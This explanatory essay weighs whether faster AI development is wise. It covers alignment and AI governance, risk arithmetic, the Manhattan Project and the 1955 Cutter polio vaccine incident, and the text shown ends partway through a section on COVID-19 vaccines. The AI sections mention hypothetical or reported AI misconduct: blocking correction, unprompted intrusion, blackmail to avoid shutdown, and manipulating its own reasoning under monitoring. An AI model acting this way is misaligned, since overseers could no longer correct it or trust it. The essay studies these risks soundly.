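# When faster AI development would be good, and the danger of moving fast too soon

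## The question, and what "solved" would mean

Frontier AI is the most capable artificial intelligence at a given time, including systems that their developers have not released. A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build it. Several of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed humans. Researchers, governments and the companies disagree about how fast this work should go. Some would accelerate now, and some would stop for good. Many of those who want a slowdown think rapid progress would be very good once two problems are solved.

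Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The political problems are who controls advanced AI, how rivals avoid racing or fighting over it, who shares in the gains, and how to get consent for decisions about it.

If alignment and the politics of AI were both solved, faster development would be better. Delay would then let people die whom better medicine could save and withhold wealth that most of the world lacks, while preventing little harm, since the remaining dangers would be small. Without those solutions, speed increases the danger, because developers have less time to find the faults in one system before they build the next, and governments have less time to reach agreements. The conflict, accidents, seizure of power or institutional breakdown that follow when capability advances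 faster than alignment and politics can be called chaos risk. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, reasons this way. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) illustrates how much wealth is at stake. To pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output, the economy would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings would take about two centuries at that pace. The paper cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that with emulated human brains at work the economy might double every year or even every month. His argument is conjecture about a technology nobody has built, but the conditional claim doesn't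 depend on it, because even a doubling every ten years would make a long delay expensive.

### Four combinations

Either problem could be solved without the other, so there are four possible outcomes. If both were solved, AI systems might design a tuberculosis drug in weeks and plan its trials. Inspectors from several governments could see what the systems were doing and switch them off, and the licence fees would go into a fund on which every country had a claim. Anyone who proposed waiting another year would then have to justify the delay.

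AI alignment could be solved while political problems remain. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a dictator who gives command of the army to an AI general, which invades a neighbouring country and seizes its territory. If the dictator intended this, Carlsmith points out, the AI has not gone "rogue". Bostrom and colleagues add that automated surveillance and security could let a regime survive without support from wider elites or the public.

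The major powers might solve the political problem without solving alignment. They could sign a treaty, pool their chips in a joint laboratory and agree on how to divide the proceeds. The laboratory's AI system could then pass its tests, take over most of the computer security because it does the job better than the staff, and use that position to block every attempt to correct it. The treaty would still help, because governments that can agree to share the gains can probably also agree to halt, provided someone detects the fault in time.

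In a scenario where neither problem is solved, two rival states each believe the other is months from superintelligence. Both cut their testing short and hand research to systems whose aims nobody has verified. One of these systems breaks into the other side's data centres without being told to, and that side's government takes the intrusion for an act of war. The first half of this scenario follows a well-understood mechanism. Bostrom and colleagues describe how developers in a race spend less on safety research, allow less time for testing, and drop control methods that use extra computing power or reduce performance.

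People who expect a rival to misuse AI see unsolved politics as a reason to hurry. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The political problem and the alignment problem also affect each other. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the existential risk from misalignment (the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) at 7% if there is political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He thinks the risk depends strongly on how hard people try to reduce it.

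### What it would take to solve alignment

Carlsmith calls alignment solved when someone has built superintelligent agents, can safely draw out their main beneficial abilities, and has avoided "loss of control", in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. Short of solving the problem, people can avoid it by never building such agents, as is the case today, or handle it by building them but using them only for restricted tasks such as mathematics. Either course might still deliver much of the benefit through narrower or less autonomous systems, perhaps more slowly and at greater cost.

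Carlsmith does not adopt stricter standards for solving alignment. Safety at all scales would require being able to continue safely to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build. Fully competitive safety would also require that a careful developer can keep up with a completely reckless one. Complete alignment would require AIs that share all the values humans would endorse after ideal reflection. His own definition does not guarantee safety even for the next few decades, because one developer may "solve" alignment while a rogue AI is already loose or more reckless rivals hold most of the power. Solving alignment in this sense is therefore a weak basis for deciding how fast to develop AI. Whether alignment counts as solved also depends heavily on the "alignment tax", the extra time and money that safe methods require. This makes it partly a political matter, because a developer without rivals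 could bear a tax that would be ruinous in a race.

Even for a single model, tests of alignment give an estimate with a margin of error. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, one AI tries to lure another into misbehaviour, for instance by casting it as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and a third AI judges the transcript. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the company, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that scores on this test improved greatly between the Claude models of May and November 2025. "Agentic misalignment", which covers behaviour such as blackmailing people to prevent a shutdown, fell to essentially zero. But Leike describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. When they no longer can, raising the score will mean trusting a test that nobody can check by hand. Leike plans to build an AI alignment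 researcher of roughly human ability and let it tackle this harder case. A reader replied that copies of one model would share the same subtle errors of judgement, with no independent group to catch them. Leike is counting on people being able to read and understand the AI researcher's work, which helps only if they can keep up with the volume of it.

Alignment can also improve while the evidence for it gets weaker. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's main check is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this check less and less. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they do more without writing any. Because no satisfactory theory predicts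 how training carries over to unfamiliar situations, he thinks being able to test alignment is arguably more important than the techniques for producing it. More capable models also need to be better aligned, because the stakes are higher. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes alignment improving with capability, but not by enough to match those stakes.

The word "aligned" also leaves open whom the system is aligned to. Pachocki separates goal alignment, in which the AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, in which it holds to general principles such as honesty when instructions are unclear or conflicting. A system with only goal alignment serves whoever gives it orders. Leike concedes that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as smart.

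### What the political side contains

Bostrom and colleagues wrote their paper to identify what people with very different values should all want more of if superintelligence is coming. Four of these desiderata, as they call them, bear directly on speed. "Expeditious progress" combines a high probability of eventually reaching safe superintelligence with AI progress fast enough to make useful products widely available in good time. These can conflict, since a delay may raise the probability but hold up the products. "AI safety" means having techniques that make superintelligence behave as intended without excessive cost, delay or loss of performance, and generally cautious conditions when it emerges.

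"Conditional stabilization" is the most demanding, because it requires that someone be able to take drastic measures in time if nothing else could prevent a catastrophic failure of coordination. The paper's examples are a single world decision-making authority, intensive global surveillance, and strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. Many people would consider any of these a political disaster in itself, and Carlsmith calls some such mechanisms "quite scary in their own right". "Non-turbulence" means that the path avoids excessive losses from "chaos and conflict", and that political systems keep order and adapt to change along the way.

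The list also covers fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares in its risk, so under "universal benefit" she should also share in the gains. "Continuity" means that wealth and power should neither concentrate nor change hands more than necessary. Both should be settled before the transition, because afterward the people who would have to give something up may be too powerful to compel.

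Bostrom and colleagues allow two solutions to the problem of pace. Governments may become able to decide and act quickly, or they may become able to moderate the technology's pace until slower procedures can work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Bostrom and colleagues' desiderata are unranked directions of improvement without thresholds, so politics, like alignment, has no definite point at which it is solved.

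### The risk of waiting and the risk of going ahead

State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, while step risk comes from making an advance, regardless of how fast people make it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and gives asteroids as an example of state risk, since a collision becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a defence. Creating superintelligence is the standard example of a step.

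Some invented figures show how state risk and step risk interact. Suppose causes other than AI carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe per year, a safe superintelligence would remove that risk, and building superintelligence today carries a one-off risk of 10%. Waiting twenty years adds about 2% of state risk. If research during those years halves the step risk to 5%, the total risk is 1 − (0.999²⁰ × 0.95), or about 6.9%, so waiting is safer than building today. If research lowers the step risk only to 9%, the total is 10.8% and waiting is more dangerous. The break-even step risk is about 8.2%. If the risk from other causes is 0.5% a year, waiting is more dangerous even when research halves the step risk, because the total reaches 14%.

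*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) states that delay tends to lower total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and to raise it otherwise. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in 2014 that the state risks were comparatively low. The notes add that concern for people now alive favours speed, since advanced technology might save them. Delay changes a step risk only through the work people do in that time. Existing AI also creates state risk, for instance through models that Pachocki describes as becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, so a pause today would leave people exposed to some risk from AI.

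### Order, and three kinds of speed

Bostrom had earlier proposed an alternative to choosing between fast and slow development. *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that nobody can reliably prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on, say, a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. But people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom called for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Vaccines and sensors would come before biological weapons, and defences against destructive nanomachines before the machines themselves. He wanted superintelligence early for the same reason, because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little against the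 dangers of superintelligence.

Applied to AI, the principle puts alignment, monitoring and defence ahead of raw capability, but these can't always be separated from capability. Pachocki notes that concrete advances in alignment have been closely intertwined with general progress, as when reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. He regards the need for defensive systems as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Someone would also have to fund the work that the principle prioritises. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, recasts alignment as the problem of bringing a liberal society's values and institutions, crucially including the market, into line with these priorities.

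"Faster" can refer to research, deployment or diffusion. Research speed is the rate at which developers raise frontier capability. Deployment speed is how soon they put a system into use, and diffusion speed is how quickly it spreads through hospitals, firms, schools and ministries. A country could slow research and still speed up diffusion. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) summarises proposals of this type, which would shift computing power and talent towards running existing models and building applications, while accelerating work to make automated AI research safer. Most patients would benefit from AI through diffusion, but a system that already directs research inside a laboratory could be dangerous without ever being released.

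Rapid deployment leaves people less time to learn whether a technology is harmful and to build the institutions or technical safeguards that would make it less so. In the model of *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a harmful technology can become safe at a rate λ(l, t), where l is the scale of use and t is time. This rate falls or stays level as l grows, so problems are no easier to fix at large scale and may be harder.

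Pachocki has said that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. As of December 2026, this is the most direct statement on alignment from inside a leading developer. The United States and China have agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes that understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

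## The atomic bomb, built before any agreement to control it

The United States built a working atomic bomb six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission. The bomb worked as its designers intended, but governments had no agreement on who should control such weapons, how many there should be, or who could inspect the factories. The closest equivalent in AI would be an aligned system that nobody knows how to govern.

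### The race with Germany

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus and release energy. By the following spring the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Many of the physicists who pressed Britain and the United States to respond were refugees from Hitler. Two of them, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in early 1940 that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. They told the British government that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon, so the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat to use one in return.

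Once the US government was committed, heavy spending sped up the work. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts the programme's total cost at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. A slow and badly run committee spent only $15 million in the first three years. General Leslie Groves took over what became the Manhattan Project in September 1942, and it spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years. In June 1944 it employed about 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. The programme still cost no more than nine days of American war spending, so Groves could afford to try nearly every method at once. His teams made a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb by completely different processes, and American aircraft dropped them within three days of each other.

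Germany gave up on a bomb in 1942, and its physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Allies spied surprisingly little on the German programme and did not know this. In 1943 some leading American physicists, afraid that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, began theoretical work on doing the same. Ord nevertheless thinks the race was reasonable. The Germans had committed early, and they spent more on their V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb.

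### Why the work continued

In November 1944, the Alsos Mission, an Allied intelligence team that followed the advancing troops, captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later pointed out that this was eight months before the first American test, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

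Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner that March at which Groves said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. He also recalls why colleagues said they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how it would be used. He wrote this from memory some forty years later, but Holdren, in *Retrospective*, also describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to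 tell anyone why he was leaving, so his colleagues could not hear or answer his argument.

The war with Japan was a real reason to finish the bomb, but it wasn't the reason for starting it. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says the goal shifted from a deterrent to a first-strike weapon. By the end of 1944 the project had also spent most of its money. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason. The Hiroshima bomb, dropped on 6 August 1945, had killed about 140,000 people by the end of the year, and the Nagasaki bomb killed roughly 60% as many.

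### Could the first test ignite the atmosphere?

The project did settle one safety question before its first test. In the summer of 1942, a group under Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of Los Alamos, studied whether a fission explosion could set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller noticed that the heat might also fuse the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea. If each region heated the next one enough, the reaction would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk.

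The fire could spread only if hot air gained more energy from fusing nitrogen than it lost as its electrons radiated energy away. Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that this would not happen. By 1946, Teller and two colleagues had finished a fuller version of the argument. In it they deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen nuclei react, and the losses still exceeded the gains. Even so, they wanted more work done because nobody had measured the reaction.

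Ord credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously, but he is less impressed by how they checked it. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. He thinks a second team should have worked on the problem independently, and a "red team" should have made the strongest case for stopping.

He cites Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, as evidence that such precautions matter. Los Alamos predicted a yield of 5 megatons, assuming that lithium-7, one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel, would contribute nothing. It contributed more energy than the other isotope, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force, spreading radiation over a much larger area than planned. The scientists had spent longer on this calculation than on the one in 1942, and they knew more about fusion by then. The comparison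 is imperfect, because ruling out ignition requires only a sufficient margin rather than the accurate figure needed to predict a yield. But the scientists at Castle Bravo had wrongly left out a reaction, and a margin calculated for the known reactions gives little protection against that kind of error.

AI developers can't yet do even this much. Teller's colleagues had equations for the process they feared, but Pachocki concedes that no comparable theory exists for AI training.

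### The Franck Report

In 1944, before the bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on controlling it. Churchill refused. Ord writes that Bohr had won Roosevelt over, but Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Bohr had little effect on the president beyond making himself look like a security risk.

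On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory formed their own committee soon after they heard. On 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues warned in *The Franck Report* (1945) that a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. They argued that secrecy would not prevent a race, because scientists everywhere knew the basic facts, and that buying up uranium would not either, because the Soviet Union was so large that it was bound to have some.

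The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it on a city would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. To control the weapon, it suggested either rationing uranium ore, which would also rule out nuclear power, or letting countries produce uranium freely while inspectors accounted for every pound.

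Franck and colleagues also concluded that the case for waiting to reveal the bomb was stronger if control was hopeless. A race would start when rivals learned that the bomb worked, so each year of secrecy would give the United States time to add to its stockpile. They made an exception if the public would not pay for further work without a demonstration. The government's scientific advisers reluctantly reported that they could not find a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender.

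### The plans of 1946

After Hiroshima, ideas that would have seemed naive a year earlier became official American policy. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, oversaw a plan that Oppenheimer and other consultants finished drafting in March 1946. The consultants did not believe that inspection alone could work, so they wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant. The plants would be spread across countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages and its bombs last.

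President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it harsher. The Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original as relying on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch added "swift, and sure punishment" for violators, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, returned mining to private companies, and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. Five days after he presented it in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all atomic weapons be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect, with the veto intact and each state punishing its own violators. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

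Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Any handover had to happen in stages, and each stage would have favoured one side. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, their scientific progress and their uranium reserves. Baruch wanted them to reveal both before the Americans gave anything up. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb anyway, and a US war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb from August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

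### The arms race and the treaties

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Chicago scientists had forecast this far better than the war planners. Spies probably saved the Soviet programme a year or two, and its head once noted that one recent batch of stolen documents ran to about 3,000 pages. Ord argues that if secrets leak within two months to two years even from a laboratory as guarded as Los Alamos, an AI developer who leaves safety work until just before general intelligence will have almost no lead left in which to do it.

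The four years of American monopoly were also dangerous. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute American restraint partly to a public tired of war, and partly to a shortage of bombs (13 at the end of 1947) and of intelligence about targets. Officials who overestimated how long the monopoly would last also saw less reason to strike.

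The Soviet test spurred the United States to build the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a weapon partly powered by fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. The two countries' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Countries agreed to controls late and piecemeal. The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had far less power than the authority originally planned. Under the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but kept testing underground. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers that signed promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Neither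 treaty capped the arsenals, which peaked at around 70,000 warheads worldwide in the mid-1980s. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that for superintelligence, too, partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

### How far the comparison holds

The Manhattan Project continued after the fear that started it had passed. An AI race could also continue even if, for instance, American companies learned that their Chinese rivals were much further behind than they had thought. By then the American companies would have staff, investors and half-built data centres, and probably a new reason to continue.

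Whether agreement gets harder once a weapon exists is less clear. In 1946 one side had the bomb and the other did not, so every proposed sequence of steps was unfair to one of them. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military power among the changes that might have made a bargain possible, and the treaties of the 1960s did come after both sides had hydrogen bombs. The worst time to negotiate may be while one side is ahead. Bohr's proposal would have faced that problem too, although Ord thinks the Allies had little to lose by trying it, since Soviet spies already had the secrets. An agreement before 1945 may also have been impossible because governments and the public took international control seriously only after two cities had been destroyed. If the Americans had refused to build the bomb until others agreed to control it, they might have been waiting for an agreement that almost nobody yet saw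 a need for.

Defenders of rapid development can fairly cite the fact that no nuclear war has followed. This counts against the most pessimistic estimates of the risk, but it doesn't show that the race was safe. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% a year since 1949, the odds of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 46%. At 3% a year, they would have been about 10%.

AI also differs from the bomb in ways that mostly make control harder. Governments paid for the bomb and could have cancelled it, whereas private companies lead AI development and may continue whatever governments do. AI already earns money in most industries, while nuclear energy had little proven commercial value in 1946, so halting AI would bring immediate losses. Enriching uranium required vast factories, and Oak Ridge alone took 60% of the project's budget. Training a frontier model is also expensive,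 but the finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, and inspectors can't detect a training run from across a border as they can a nuclear test. Unlike a bomb, which does nothing until someone sets it off, an AI system can take actions nobody ordered, including to avoid being shut down.

Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and that their interests are less completely opposed. But they also observe that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, and they see no similar limit for AI. The superpowers could accept limits on their weapons in the 1960s partly because falling slightly behind no longer mattered much. If a small lead in AI keeps its value, rivals may never reach the point where they can accept such limits.

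## Polio vaccine in 1955 and COVID-19 vaccines in 2020

Like the Manhattan Project, two later American vaccine programmes saved time by spending money. In April 1955 the government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within hours of hearing that it worked, and by the end of the month one manufacturer's doses had given children polio. In 2020 companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year without a comparable disaster. Each programme moved faster than any before it, so speed alone can't explain why only one went wrong.

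### The Francis trial

Poliovirus usually causes no symptoms, but it sometimes attacks the nervous system and paralyses the limbs or the muscles used in breathing. Salk's vaccine contained all three types of the virus, inactivated with formaldehyde so that they could no longer cause disease but would still provoke antibodies. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, sponsored a trial in 1954, and Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan analysed the results. According to *A calculated risk* (Meldrum, 1998), 623,972 schoolchildren received injections of vaccine or placebo, and researchers only observed more than a million others.

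In eleven states children received either the vaccine or a placebo injection, while in 33 others they received the vaccine or nothing, according to TIME's *The big news came in three words*. The placebo allowed a better comparison, because families who volunteer for a vaccine may differ from families who don't. In the placebo areas, 200,745 children completed the vaccine course and 201,229 completed the placebo course, according to *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial*. Paralytic polio developed in 33 of the vaccinated children and 115 of those given the placebo, a reduction of about 71%. Francis put the protection at 60 to 70% against type 1, the most common type, and at least 90% against types 2 and 3, according to PBS's *The day polio began losing its grip on America*. Meldrum puts the protection against paralytic polio in general at 80 to 90%.

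The organisers of the trial took great care over safety. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), three laboratories tested every lot: the manufacturer's, Salk's, and the federal Laboratory of Biologics Control. Of the first six lots, two failed the federal tests and two more failed the manufacturers' tests. The foundation's advisers then postponed the trial by four weeks to review more lots, and Salk meanwhile finished injecting some 7,500 children in the Pittsburgh area with commercially made vaccine. To reduce variation, the foundation used vaccine from only the two largest producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in California, also made lots that passed the tests, but the trial did not use them.

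### Six licences in one day

In August 1954, before Francis had any results, the foundation ordered up to 27 million one-cubic-centimetre doses of vaccine so that five manufacturers would keep producing it. From January 1955, the companies sent samples and production records to the federal laboratory. Francis announced on 12 April that the vaccine worked. Consultants met that day and unanimously recommended licensing it, and the government licensed six companies. The laboratory released 13 lots within two days and 40 within about two weeks.

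The Public Health Service's laboratory did not repeat the triple testing of the year before. The Service acknowledged that the laboratory had released most lots after reviewing the manufacturers' paperwork. It had completed tests for live virus in tissue culture (cells grown in glass) on only about half of the lots, and tests in monkeys on six. For the trial, the foundation had required manufacturers to report any difficulty in eliminating live virus and to produce 11 successive lots free of it, according to City Journal's *Why New Vaccines Are Scarce*. The federal laboratory dropped this requirement, though it might have exposed the problem.

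### How live virus got through

Salk's method relied on formaldehyde killing the virus at a predictable rate. If it kills the same fraction of the surviving virus each day, a few extra days of treatment should leave almost none, which provides a wide margin of safety. But Offit writes in *Companies Courts and Cutter Case* that poor filtration had left cell debris in the vaccine, which shielded some of the virus particles from the formaldehyde. Gavi's *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*, a review of his book on the subject, notes that he traced the filtration problem to more than one company, although other circumstances made Cutter's vaccine by far the most dangerous.

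The required tests could easily miss surviving live virus because they used small samples. If one dose in a thousand contained live virus, a test on 100 doses would miss it about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), yet a batch of 100,000 doses would give live virus to about 100 children. The monkey test was also less sensitive than the tissue culture test. Eklund, Bell and Gerloff, in *Poliomyelitis in Idaho After Use of Live Virus Vaccine*, report that investigators later found all three types of live virus in both of the lots used in Idaho's schools, but they used monkeys that had also received cortisone.

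The companies already had evidence that the process was unreliable. Their own tests had "not infrequently" found live virus after inactivation should have been complete. They discarded those lots, and the official forms covered only the lots that a company wanted to sell. On 5 and 6 May, a government subcommittee met the six manufacturers, who supplied data on everything they had made, including the failures. This check took only a two-day meeting, and it might have prevented the disaster if someone had asked for the data earlier.

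City Journal argues that Cutter followed its instructions exactly and made technical mistakes that nobody could have blamed it for at the time. Surgeon General Leonard Scheele also said that investigators had found no evidence of deliberate short cuts, according to TIME's *Cutter Verdict* (1955). The investigators blamed "fundamental weaknesses" in the government's own safety tests.

### Counting the victims

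On 25 April officials learned of a child in Chicago who had become paralysed about a week after receiving Cutter vaccine. Five similar reports came from California the next day. On 27 April Scheele asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and within an hour the company had notified all its distributors.

Published counts of the victims differ, mainly because they measure different things. *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* lists 204 cases by late October: 79 in vaccinated people, 105 in their families and 20 in their communities. Of these, 158 involved paralysis, and 11 people died. The federal surveillance unit excluded cases that began after certain dates, and in August it stopped collecting reports of community cases. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* gives a later total of 260. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*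 gives 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths, while Offit gives 200 and 10.

Some sources give much larger figures. Offit writes that 70,000 people developed mild polio, and Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, puts the total at 40,000 cases. These can only be estimates, because mild polio looks like many other illnesses. In Idaho, about 20% of 649 vaccinated children had a headache, fever or similar complaint one to two weeks after the injection, but Eklund and colleagues could not attribute all these complaints to the vaccine because respiratory infections were common at the time.

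The total also depends on how far investigators follow the chain of infection. The surveillance unit attributed 61 cases in Idaho to the vaccine. Eklund and colleagues linked 81 cases to vaccinated children or their contacts, and found another 86 that had no known link or began later. They thought these were probably at least the third cycle of infection after the vaccinations. Around 160 to 200 people paralysed and 10 or 11 dead is therefore a reasonable estimate of the direct harm, and the full toll may be higher.

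### Suspension and recovery

On 7 May, Scheele recommended suspending all polio vaccination. Inspectors visited the factories one by one, and officials cleared some Parke Davis vaccine again on 13 May. On 26 May the government adopted stricter requirements. Manufacturers had to sample the vaccine more uniformly and run more tests at two critical points, including a tissue culture test on vaccine from the final containers. They also had to send samples of every batch to federal laboratories, according to TIME. Government scientists began working inside the plants, and a larger Division of Biologics Standards replaced the old laboratory. By November, Langmuir and colleagues had found no evidence against any lot that met the new standards.

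The vaccine itself was a success. The 1952 epidemic had caused about 13,600 cases of paralysis in just 21 states. TIME's *Polio Shot Controversy* (1962) reported fewer than 450 in the whole country so far that year, and CDC (1964) counted 69 by mid-September 1964. Some of the later decline may be due to Albert Sabin's oral vaccine, which was in wide use by 1962.

### What a delay would have cost in 1955

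Delaying vaccination would have left more children exposed to natural polio. In Langmuir and colleagues' preliminary figures for 11 states and New York City, about 3 in every 100,000 vaccinated children developed paralytic polio during the 1955 season, compared with about 13 in every 100,000 unvaccinated children. Vaccination therefore seems to have prevented about 10 cases of paralysis per 100,000 children. More than 5 million people had received an injection by early May, so by this rough estimate, postponing them all until after the season would have led to about 500 more cases, well above the number of people the Cutter vaccine paralysed.

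But the missing checks would not have taken a whole season. Officials wrote the new requirements within about a month of the first reports, and polio usually peaks after spring. The Public Health Service calculated that the 4.8 million children vaccinated in the foundation's clinics would normally have had about 36 cases of polio, paralytic or not, between 20 April and 21 May. A month's delay might therefore have allowed a few dozen cases, many without paralysis, and could have prevented at least 158 cases of paralysis. These figures are rough because the 1955 studies did not assign children to groups at random and polio varied greatly from year to year.

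The haste also slowed the programme. TIME reported that by late summer only 6.5 million children had received the vaccine, instead of the planned 20 million. At 10 cases of paralysis per 100,000 children, that shortfall could account for up to 1,350 cases, several times the direct harm. The true figure is probably lower, because the original schedule was unrealistic for a safe vaccine. In May two manufacturers were already struggling to produce consistent lots.

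### Operation Warp Speed

Vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years to develop, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* explains that manufacturers normally expand production only once they know that a vaccine works and have approval to sell it. This protects their money, but the first patients have to wait longer while factories scale up.

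Scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the virus. The first volunteer received an injection 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. In May the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to fund and coordinate the rest of the work. *Maintaining Warp Speed* describes how large-scale manufacturing began alongside laboratory studies and clinical trials. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have gone to waste and the government would have lost much of the money.

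The government agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts the programme's purchase orders at $29.2 billion. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* reports more than $18 billion for development and for doses bought before the trials finished.

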